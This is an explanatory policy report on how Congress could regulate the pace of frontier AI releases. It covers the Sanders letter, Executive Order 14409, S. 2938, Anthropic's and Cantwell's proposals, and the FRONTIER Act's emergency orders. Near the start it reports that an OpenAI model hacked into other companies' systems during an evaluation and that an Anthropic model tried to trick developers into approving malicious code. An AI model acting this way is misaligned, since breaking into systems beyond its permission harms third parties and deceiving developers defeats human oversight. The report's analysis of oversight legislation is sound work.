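# How the US Senate could regulate the pace of frontier AI releases

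## What has the Senate threatened, and what rules exist now?

On August 10, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wrote to the heads of the American AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He told them to pause development of their technology and warned that the Senate would act if they did not. All three companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. No federal statute controls how fast a company may build such a model or when it may release one. Congress could pass such a statute, and the Senate also has some powers it can use without passing anything.

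### The letter of August 10

Sanders (2026) wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, arguing that their companies are losing control of what they make. He cites several incidents from that summer. Researchers had just used AI to create new viruses for the first time. In July an OpenAI model hacked into another company's computers, which Sanders calls a clear violation of federal law. Anthropic and Meta then reviewed their own systems and reported that their models had also escaped control. According to TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* (2026), the OpenAI model broke into several online services, including the AI development platform Hugging Face, and the Anthropic model tried to trick real developers into approving malicious code.

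Sanders then cites the companies' own promises and writes that the moment to act on them "is here." In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever its ability to scale outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In 2025 Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached a "critical risk threshold" if the company could not mitigate the risk. OpenAI said the same year that it would "halt further development" at a critical level of capability until it had strong safeguards in place.

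Each company judges for itself whether its promise applies. Meta's takes effect only if Meta finds the risk critical and also finds no way to reduce it. OpenAI's no longer applies once OpenAI decides that its safeguards are strong enough. Sanders has the strongest case against OpenAI, which had announced the week before that its coming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. But OpenAI responded by slowing the model's release, and the promise Sanders quotes was about development. For Anthropic and Meta, the letter cites incidents but no finding by either company that a model had crossed its threshold. Much of the case for a statute is that it could take these judgments away from the companies.

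If the companies do not take "appropriate action", Sanders writes, "my colleagues and I in the U.S. Senate will." The letter contains no bill, no deadline and no description of what the Senate would do. Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026) reports that Sanders promised legislation to pause development, which is a reasonable guess at what Sanders wanted but goes further than the letter. Sanders ties the threat to a demand for a pause in development, which is a much larger demand than slowing the release of finished models.

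A senator's letter has no legal force, so the three companies could ignore this one without penalty. Congress would have to pass a law to bind them. A member introduces a bill in the House or the Senate, and the chamber refers it to the committee that handles the subject. The committee can hold hearings and rewrite the text. Most bills get no further, because the chair never calls a vote. A bill that the committee approves goes to the full chamber. The House passes it by simple majority, which is 218 votes if all 435 members take part. A simple majority is also enough for final passage in the Senate, but it normally takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and reach that vote. Both chambers have to pass the same text within one two-year Congress, and the president then signs or vetoes it. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses, so sponsors will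 have to start again in the 120th. Even a signed law may change little at first, since Congress often leaves the details to an agency, which must write regulations before companies know precisely what they have to do.

### What a rule can aim at

A pace rule is any legal requirement that delays, stops or sets conditions on developing or deploying a model. Its drafters must decide which models and activities it covers.

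The first choice is harder than it looks. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones. That is how most people use the term, but "today's most advanced" moves every few months, and a company needs to know in advance whether the law applies to it. Several bills therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and draw the line at 10^26. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model trains on. By that rule, a model with a trillion parameters crosses the line at about 17 trillion tokens:

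6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26

Developers can calculate this before training starts, which is the measure's main attraction. But compute is only a proxy for capability. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a model below the threshold may be able to do what only models above it could do a year or two earlier. Testing a model's capabilities measures the danger more directly, but developers have to build the model first.

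The second choice is which activity to regulate. Development is building a model, chiefly by training it. Deployment is making the model available outside the company, whether by selling it, offering online access or publishing its weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who downloads them can copy and run). Internal use is the developer's own use of the model before deploying it, or without ever deploying it, including to help build the next model.

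A rule that covers only deployment does not govern how a company uses a model internally. OpenAI's models broke into another company's network during an internal evaluation, according to a letter that five senators sent to the administration on August 3 (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). A law requiring testing before release would not have applied to that evaluation. A company could also keep a model from the public for a year and use it to write code for its successor while complying with every release rule. Under a ban on new training runs, a company could still sell the models it had already trained or publish their weights. A limit on internal use would not protect customers. Covering all of this requires several provisions, and the bill that Sanders unveiled in September has them. It would pause development, require federal approval before release and separately ban "AI building AI",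 according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

### Executive Order 14409

Congress has enacted no such law. It had "so far done little to rein in the AI industry", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and that was still true in early December, though several states have passed their own AI laws. The closest thing to a federal release rule is an executive order, an instruction from the president to federal agencies that a later president can revoke.

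President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking how good models are at cyber operations, and a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmarking process to decide which models are covered. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

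The 30 days come before the first limited release to selected organizations, which may be well before the public launch. They are also a maximum, so a developer could offer three days, or none, since the arrangement is optional. The order gives the government no power to refuse a release if it dislikes what it finds. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An earlier version of the order had a review period of 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

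The order's scope is narrow too. The benchmark measures cyber capability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing viruses, the first danger on Sanders's list, might never count as covered. Outsiders cannot check how the framework deals with such cases. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* on August 4 that the White House had decided not to publish it and to share the details only with companies that may take part. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a coalition argued that Congress needs to see the framework if it is going to turn any of it into law.

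The administration still has some power over frontier models. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control authority to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell in real time who was a foreign national, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The department let a set of trusted partners back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. The government had in effect stopped a frontier model for 18 days, using a law written for exports, and it did not disclose its reason at the time. Also in June, after talks with the administration, OpenAI limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6.

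The five senators wrote mainly about this episode. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, all Democrats, asked which legal powers the administration meant to use, who decides, and how a company can contest a decision. In their letter, published by Sen. Gillibrand's office, they conclude that a rigorous and predictable review process "requires a statutory framework". Their reasons are very different from Sanders's. They worry that customers will switch to Chinese models if they cannot predict whether American ones will stay available, and they want clear rules partly so that companies can release models with confidence. When Sanders wrote of "my colleagues and I" a week later, at least five of those colleagues wanted a law, but they had asked for an orderly review rather than a pause.

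### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and industry leaders signed a one-page document called the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while researchers and Sanders use the word for a future system that surpasses human intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the industry signers as Amodei, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Some later reports list Altman instead of Brockman.

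The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces long passages of the accord. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats, and to make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and then an independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems the auditors find. The companies also agree to meet and set common standards.

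The accord goes further than the executive order in that it covers training as well as release. But it has no penalties or means of enforcement, and it doesn't say who picks the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* points out. Trump called it "morally binding" and, Rugaber and colleagues report, suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

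The accord Trump signed says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which sponsors of an audit bill can quote to him. But the four steps contain no waiting period and attach no consequence to a bad audit, so a company could fail its audit and still release the model. Codifying them word for word would create oversight, but Congress would have to add any provision that slows releases. Trump made clear on the day of the signing that he opposed slowing the technology. "I will never stifle the growth" of it, he said that morning, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

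### Who controls Congress

When Sanders wrote his letter in August, Republicans held both chambers, and neither he nor any Democratic colleague could schedule a committee vote or bring a bill to the floor without them. Axios wrote in *Sanders calls for AI development pause* that AI legislation, especially from a progressive like Sanders, was unlikely to pass in that Congress. It expected bills meant to send a message, and investigations if Democrats won a chamber.

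Democrats won both chambers in November. They will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44 when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. First reports gave them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173. A recount in Minnesota brought them to 260 on December 3, the largest majority for either party since the 1990 elections, according to Lee (2026) in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*. Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on December 12, and Republicans are favored in both, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. If Republicans win both, the House will stand at 260 to 175.

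House Democrats hold 260 seats, so they can lose 42 of their own members on a vote and still reach 218. In the Senate, their 56 seats let them choose the committee chairs and decide what comes to the floor, but leave them four votes short of the 60 normally needed to end debate. Trump can also veto bills until January 2029. Sanders, the senior minority member of the Senate's health and labor committee, gains some standing because the person in that position usually becomes chair when control switches.

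It is less clear that the new majority will take up AI first. Democrats are preparing a 100-day agenda that focuses on the cost of living and oversight of the administration, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). In the first week of December, Sanders told the Senate that AI development should be treated as a national emergency. Several AI bills and drafts were circulating in the Capitol by then, some of them bipartisan, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus among lawmakers on which ideas a final law should contain.

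## How could a law delay a model's release until it is tested?

Several proposals for a federal AI law call for outside testing of frontier models, but they differ on what then allows the developer to release the model. Suppose a company finishes training a model on March 1. If the law only requires the company to take part in testing, it can release the model once it has enrolled and handed over what the government asked for, even if the tests go badly. If the law sets a pass mark, the company must wait for a result that meets a published standard, which might take a week or never happen. A fixed waiting period of 60 days would end on April 30 whatever the tests had found, unless the law also let an agency or a court step in before then. If the law requires a license, the company must wait until an agency approves the release, and an understaffed agency can delay a model without finding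 anything wrong with it.

Most working systems of regulation mix these. The tests of hacking ability that the White House finalized in August impose none of them, because the tests are voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy, which has long experience guarding dangerous research because it oversees the laboratories that design nuclear weapons.

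The bill covers any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations. It applies to anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system, including companies that are only taking steps to start a training run, so a developer could owe the department information about a model that doesn't exist yet. The energy secretary can propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution, which the president can veto. The threshold is therefore about as hard to change as the law itself, even as it goes out of date.

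Section 4 requires developers to take part in the program and to provide, on request, whatever the secretary needs to carry out the program. That can include the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs the model, and details of its training and architecture. The weights are the most sensitive item, but the bill has no provision on how the department must protect them.

Nobody may deploy a covered system without complying with both duties. The ban covers publishing the weights but not a company's internal use of its own model.

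A violator pays at least $1 million a day. If a developer refused to hand over its training data and kept selling its model for 90 days, it would owe at least

90 × $1,000,000 = $90,000,000

The bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose a larger fine. The government could also argue that the refusal and the sales are separate violations, which would double the minimum. Even so, $90 million is small for the largest developers. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 16 hours, but the same fine could put a startup out of business.

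The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, the program would have to exist by May 30. The secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight by day 360, February 24, 2028, and update it at least once a year. The program would end after seven years, in March 2034, unless Congress renewed it. The ban on deployment has no separate start date, so it would apply from the day of signature, possibly before the program existed. Read literally, the ban could stop every release for up to three months. A court would more likely hold that nobody can breach a duty to join a program that doesn't exist, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding one line to the bill.

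Under the bill, a developer that cooperates with testing can release its model whatever the results. The program must offer classified testing, with red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies, and then give the developer a formal report on the risks. It collects data on a long list of "adverse AI incidents", including weaponization by a foreign adversary, a model deceiving its operators, and a "significant erosion" of healthy labor markets, though the last would be hard to measure in a laboratory. The program then recommends ways to contain the model, but the developer could ignore the recommendations and release the model the next day, even if testing showed it was excellent at designing viruses.

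The bill has no minimum delay either. A developer doesn't have to tell the department that a release is coming, and the department gets no set period to finish its tests before the release. Any delay would come from the secretary's requests for material. A developer with an unanswered request is out of compliance and cannot deploy, and the bill doesn't limit the number of requests. The delay would therefore depend on the secretary's attitude, since the secretary could probably hold a model back for months or could ask for nothing. Until January 2029 the secretary will be a Trump appointee, so sponsors who want a reliable delay would have to write it into the bill.

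The bill's stated purpose is only to give Congress the data it needs to regulate later, and it makes sense for that purpose. The 360-day plan must use the test results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The program must also develop options for superintelligence, up to and including nationalization. But Congress would have to pass a second law to put any of this into effect. If the department took its full 90 days to start the program, the first plan would be based on about nine months of testing. A sponsor who wanted the first law to delay releases could require developers to give notice before deployment, and extend the ban until some number of days after the department delivers its report.

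S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and it will lapse on January 3 unless Congress enacts it first. The idea has some Republican support beyond Hawley. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee included a similar title in the broad AI bill she circulated as a draft in March 2026. Senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing any comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

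### What Anthropic has proposed

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposes more than S. 2938 does. Amodei argued at the same time that Trump's executive order should go further and make testing mandatory (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

The framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A small company would therefore be exempt whatever it trained. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that automates research in ways that make the other three worse. They would publish the results and, within six months of enactment, begin using at least one outside evaluator with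 no financial stake in the company. Fines would grow with a company's global revenue, which avoids the problem with a flat fine of $1 million a day.

A government agency would review the reports and could act if it found one of four things:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access to do the job.
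- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that the models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also lists ways for Congress to restrain the agency, including requiring it to go to court for each remedy and barring it from acting on its own view of the risk. Under the second restriction, the agency would have no ground for blocking a model that an evaluator had wrongly cleared after a proper review.

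The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, compares Anthropic's framework to the testing regime of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Both make tests mandatory, but the FAA must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers on it, while a developer under Anthropic's framework needs nobody's approval to release a model. The framework's finding of danger concerns models "as deployed", so a company with a clean record could release a model before facing the agency. The agency could then stop that company's next model, which is a strong incentive to behave, but the framework has no step for holding back the first dangerous model.

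Anthropic's position has since shifted, but not steadily in one direction. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft in which the company proposed that the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). On November 30, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a looser test, under which the government could use a defined administrative process to block a commercial release, or a company's internal training and deployment, if the risk to the public is "unacceptable". Developers would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or testers they license would also examine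 the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access.

The new element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. During that period, nobody could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei calling this a "control rod" for the loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

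The waiting period would not delay any release, because a company could sell its new model to the public on the first day while its own researchers waited to use it. If the final text bound only the company that built the model, a rival could buy access that same day and use it for research, putting the developer at a disadvantage. Drafters would also have to define "significantly greater", or companies could avoid the wait by advancing in many small steps.

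Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delays would add up because the wait would apply to each new model, but research would continue in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both results come from the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so they are not independent.

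Any delay to releases would have to come from Amodei's other principles, and critics doubt that they are strong enough. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major companies already test their models before release and use outside testers, so a legal duty to do so changes little unless a bad result has consequences. This objection applies more strongly to S. 2938, which attaches no consequences to a bad result. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block releases but expects disputes over every use of it, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature to settle them.

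### Cantwell's principles

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed keeping covered models off the market until an independent audit confirms that they meet federal safety standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, October 7, 2026). The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, does not set a standard that models must meet before release. Cantwell chaired the committee from 2021 to 2025 and is in line to chair it again in January, which would give her a large say over any successor to that bill.

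The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency in the Commerce Department, would write those standards. They would cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, loss of human control, and AI agents that escape their test environments. Models that have dangerous capabilities, or that can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls, would get closer review. Testing would continue after release. In *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide told Roll Call that national security experts might test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon. The aide also said that third parties might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators.

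The outline has no legislative text. The same aide said that enforcement would have to be negotiated and could include civil or criminal penalties. Cantwell's position has changed considerably in a few months. Earlier in 2026 she co-sponsored a bill by Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, under which NIST's standards would have been voluntary. A deal with Republicans on outside testers may still be possible. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's outgoing chair, has spoken of a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, although he also wants a federal standard to address the patchwork of state laws.

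NIST is an odd choice to write binding standards. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* counts the choice in the outline's favor, because the agency usually issues voluntary guidance, writes it with the industry and updates it often. But guidance that decides whether a company may sell its product is no longer voluntary, and companies that now help NIST write its documents would have a reason to contest every line. NIST is also slow, having taken about two years to produce its first general framework for managing AI risk after Congress ordered one at the start of 2021. If a new law came into force before the standards were ready, auditors would have no standards to apply. Congress would have to decide whether companies could release models finished in the meantime, or else put temporary standards in the law itself.

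### What happens when the reviewer is late

Auditors and government testers can miss deadlines as easily as NIST can. In other industries, Congress has already had to decide what happens to a company when its review is late.

| Review | Time limit | If the agency does not act in time |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers (Hart-Scott-Rodino Act) | 30 days for most deals, longer if the agency asks for more information | The companies may merge |
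| New chemicals (Toxic Substances Control Act) | 90 days, extendable to 180 | The company keeps waiting and usually gets its fee back |
| New drugs (Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act) | 180 days, or longer by agreement | The company keeps waiting |
| New aircraft types (federal aviation law) | None for the decision | The company keeps waiting |

Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and then usually wait 30 days. In a small percentage of cases, the reviewing agency makes a "second request" for documents. The companies must then wait until 30 days after they have substantially complied, and complying can take many months. When the waiting period ends, they can merge unless the agency persuades a federal judge to stop them. The agency can also sue after the merger.

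Applied to AI, this system would give companies a date they could plan around and let a small staff of testers concentrate on the few models that worried them. But a dangerous model would be released if the testers were too slow. This is a bigger problem for models with published weights, because the developer can't recall the copies, whereas it can still switch off a model that customers use online. A law could therefore allow online access once the review period ends but require explicit approval before a developer publishes weights.

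Chemical companies used to have a similar arrangement. Under the 1976 act, they gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days' notice of a new chemical and could start making it if the agency took no action. Congress reversed this in 2016, and the EPA now has to reach a decision on each chemical before a company can make it. If the EPA misses the deadline, it generally refunds the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for a decision. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that the EPA had met the 90-day limit in fewer than one in ten of its main new-chemical reviews since 2017.

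An AI law that followed this pattern could produce the longest delays of any design that Congress might plausibly copy, since a refund would not help a company waiting to sell a frontier model. But the length of the delay would depend on the agency's backlog, so a harmless model could be held up as long as a dangerous one. The 2016 law's rule for insufficient information would be more useful for AI. When the EPA lacks the information to judge a chemical, it must issue an order limiting or prohibiting the chemical as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk. Tests of frontier models will often be inconclusive too, and an AI law could allow only a limited release in those cases.

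Drug law went through the same reversal much earlier. Under the 1938 act, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market in 1960 and 1961 by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and in 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve each drug before its sale. The statute now gives the agency 180 days to decide, but under goals negotiated with the industry, the agency aims to decide within ten months for most applications and six for urgent ones. If the agency misses its deadline, the drug stays off the market. A company can ask a court to order the agency to decide, but the court will not approve the drug.

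If Congress required approval for frontier models as it does for new drugs, developers would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, and no accepted test can yet show that about a general-purpose system. The agency would either approve very little or settle for evidence much weaker than a clinical trial. The FDA's faster process for starting human trials might suit AI better. A company can usually begin testing a drug in people 30 days after it applies, unless the agency objects. Congress could let a developer give a model to a limited group of testers on the same terms and require approval only for general release.

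The FAA certifies a new type of aircraft once it finds that the design meets its standards. The manufacturer has to wait until then, and the law sets no deadline for the agency's decision. But an application for a large airliner is valid for only five years, and a manufacturer that takes longer generally has to meet newer safety rules. For AI, a review with no deadline would give the agency time to be thorough, but a model might be obsolete before it was certified. If applications expired, developers at least could not rely on tests written for much weaker models.

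The FAA manages its workload by letting manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017 after about five years. Two of the aircraft then crashed, killing 346 people, and in 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over the employees who act for it. An AI agency would also be tempted to rely on company employees, since many of the people who best understand a frontier model work for the company that built it. To limit the risk, Anthropic's framework includes conflict-of-interest rules, ratings for evaluators, and random assignment of the best evaluators in high-stakes cases. If Congress wants to let an auditor's signature clear a model for the market, as Cantwell proposes, it would be safer to normally assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund.

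## How could a law let the government stop a model?

Testing before release will miss some dangers, and others will appear only once customers are using a model or while its developer is using it internally. For those cases, Congress could let an official issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a particular model for a limited time. The Commerce Department had no power designed for this in June 2026, when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called that an awkward use of an export law, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). Lau, Frame and Lennett report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that when the department lifted the controls, it reserved the right to reconsider.

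The most detailed proposal for emergency orders is the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Like S. 2938, it will probably lapse on January 3, but a senator could copy its text into a new bill the same week.

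### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

The act sorts developers into three tiers. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The higher tiers depend on money, which the act counts across affiliated companies over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
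| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also retain an independent verification organization (IVO) |

A company has to meet both financial tests to move up a tier. A company that had spent $30 billion in three years but earned only $4 billion would not need an IVO. An investor-funded startup with no sales would stay in the bottom tier, with no outside auditor, however dangerous its model was. The government can issue emergency orders to companies in all three tiers, but it would know least about those in the bottom tier.

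A new Commerce Department official, the under secretary for AI security, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This restriction is strange because the act also requires the under secretary to consider gains in efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

The government could issue an emergency order only over a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

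- gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Because the threshold applies to a "single incident", it can miss damage spread across many incidents. If criminals used a model for 100 unrelated break-ins that cost $20 million each, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single break-in would come close to the threshold. A model that greatly speeds up AI research would not qualify on that ground alone either, although Anthropic's framework lists this as one of its four dangers.

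### Audits and the 72-hour referral

Under the act, an auditor checks once a year whether a company follows its own safety framework. An IVO, a private body that the under secretary licenses, judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. It reports to the company and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months, and it must examine the company's internal use of models as well as its released models.

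"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. If an IVO treated this as a simple comparison of expected values, a model worth $100 billion to society could pass with a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage:

0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion

The under secretary approves each IVO's methods and could insist on more caution than that, but the act doesn't require it.

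A bad report does not delay a release. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that response is adequate. The act sets no fine for rejecting the recommendations, though the under secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory.

If an IVO determines that a model falls short in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at most. An IVO can lose its license if a model it verified turns out to fall short and it had not warned of the problem, which gives it a reason to report problems. But the company chooses its own IVO, and one known for making referrals might find few clients.

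Referrals would also start late. If the president signed the act on March 1, 2027, the under secretary would have until August 28 to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have a year from the first license to retain an IVO, so they might not need one until late August 2028 or later. The secretary could issue emergency orders without that delay and without a referral.

### How an emergency order would work

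Section 8 lets the secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. This is unusually broad among the proposals with published text, since S. 2938 would not restrict internal use. An order can also be narrow, such as barring a model from answering questions about virology or limiting it to customers whose identity the company has checked. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so the company could not avoid the order by releasing the same model under a new name.

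The secretary starts by issuing a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing it, the secretary must give the company notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger is too urgent, the secretary can skip these steps, but must explain why in writing and promptly afterwards offer the company a chance to fix the problem. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts 45 days at most.

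The company can ask for a hearing, which an officer chosen by the secretary may conduct. The secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it. To extend the restriction, the secretary must then issue a final order with a written finding that states the facts and the main reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point.

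Suppose that an IVO determines on March 1, 2029, that a newly released model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

| Date in 2029 | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 4 | The IVO refers the matter to the secretary on the last permitted day |
| March 8 | After hearing from the company, the secretary issues a provisional order |
| March 18 | The company requests a hearing on the last permitted day |
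| April 17 | The secretary's deadline for holding the hearing and deciding |
| April 20 | The secretary issues a final order, two days before the provisional order would lapse |
| July 19 | The final order expires |
| October 17 | If the secretary renewed the final order for the full 90 days, the renewal expires |

Without a renewal, customers would lose the model for 133 days. The company could shorten this by fixing the problem and asking the secretary to lift the order. It can apply at any time, and the secretary has 14 days to answer.

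If there were still no hearing decision on April 22, the provisional order would lapse before the secretary could issue a final one, and the company could put the model back on sale. The secretary could then issue a second provisional order only if the facts were materially different.

The company cannot challenge the provisional order in court until there is a final order, unless it argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. Once the order is final, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges decide this by asking whether the secretary considered the evidence and gave a rational explanation, so the secretary would win many close cases.

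A company that defied an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each violation, and each day counts as a separate one. For 90 days the maximum is

90 × $10,000,000 = $900,000,000

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about six and a half days. The government could seek more if the company broke several parts of the order at once. Executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for anyone who willfully violates an order or directs someone else to.

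### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 would also be the only way for a federal agency or the president to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorize such a restriction unless it expressly mentioned section 8. A company could sue to stop an official who tried to impose one by other means.

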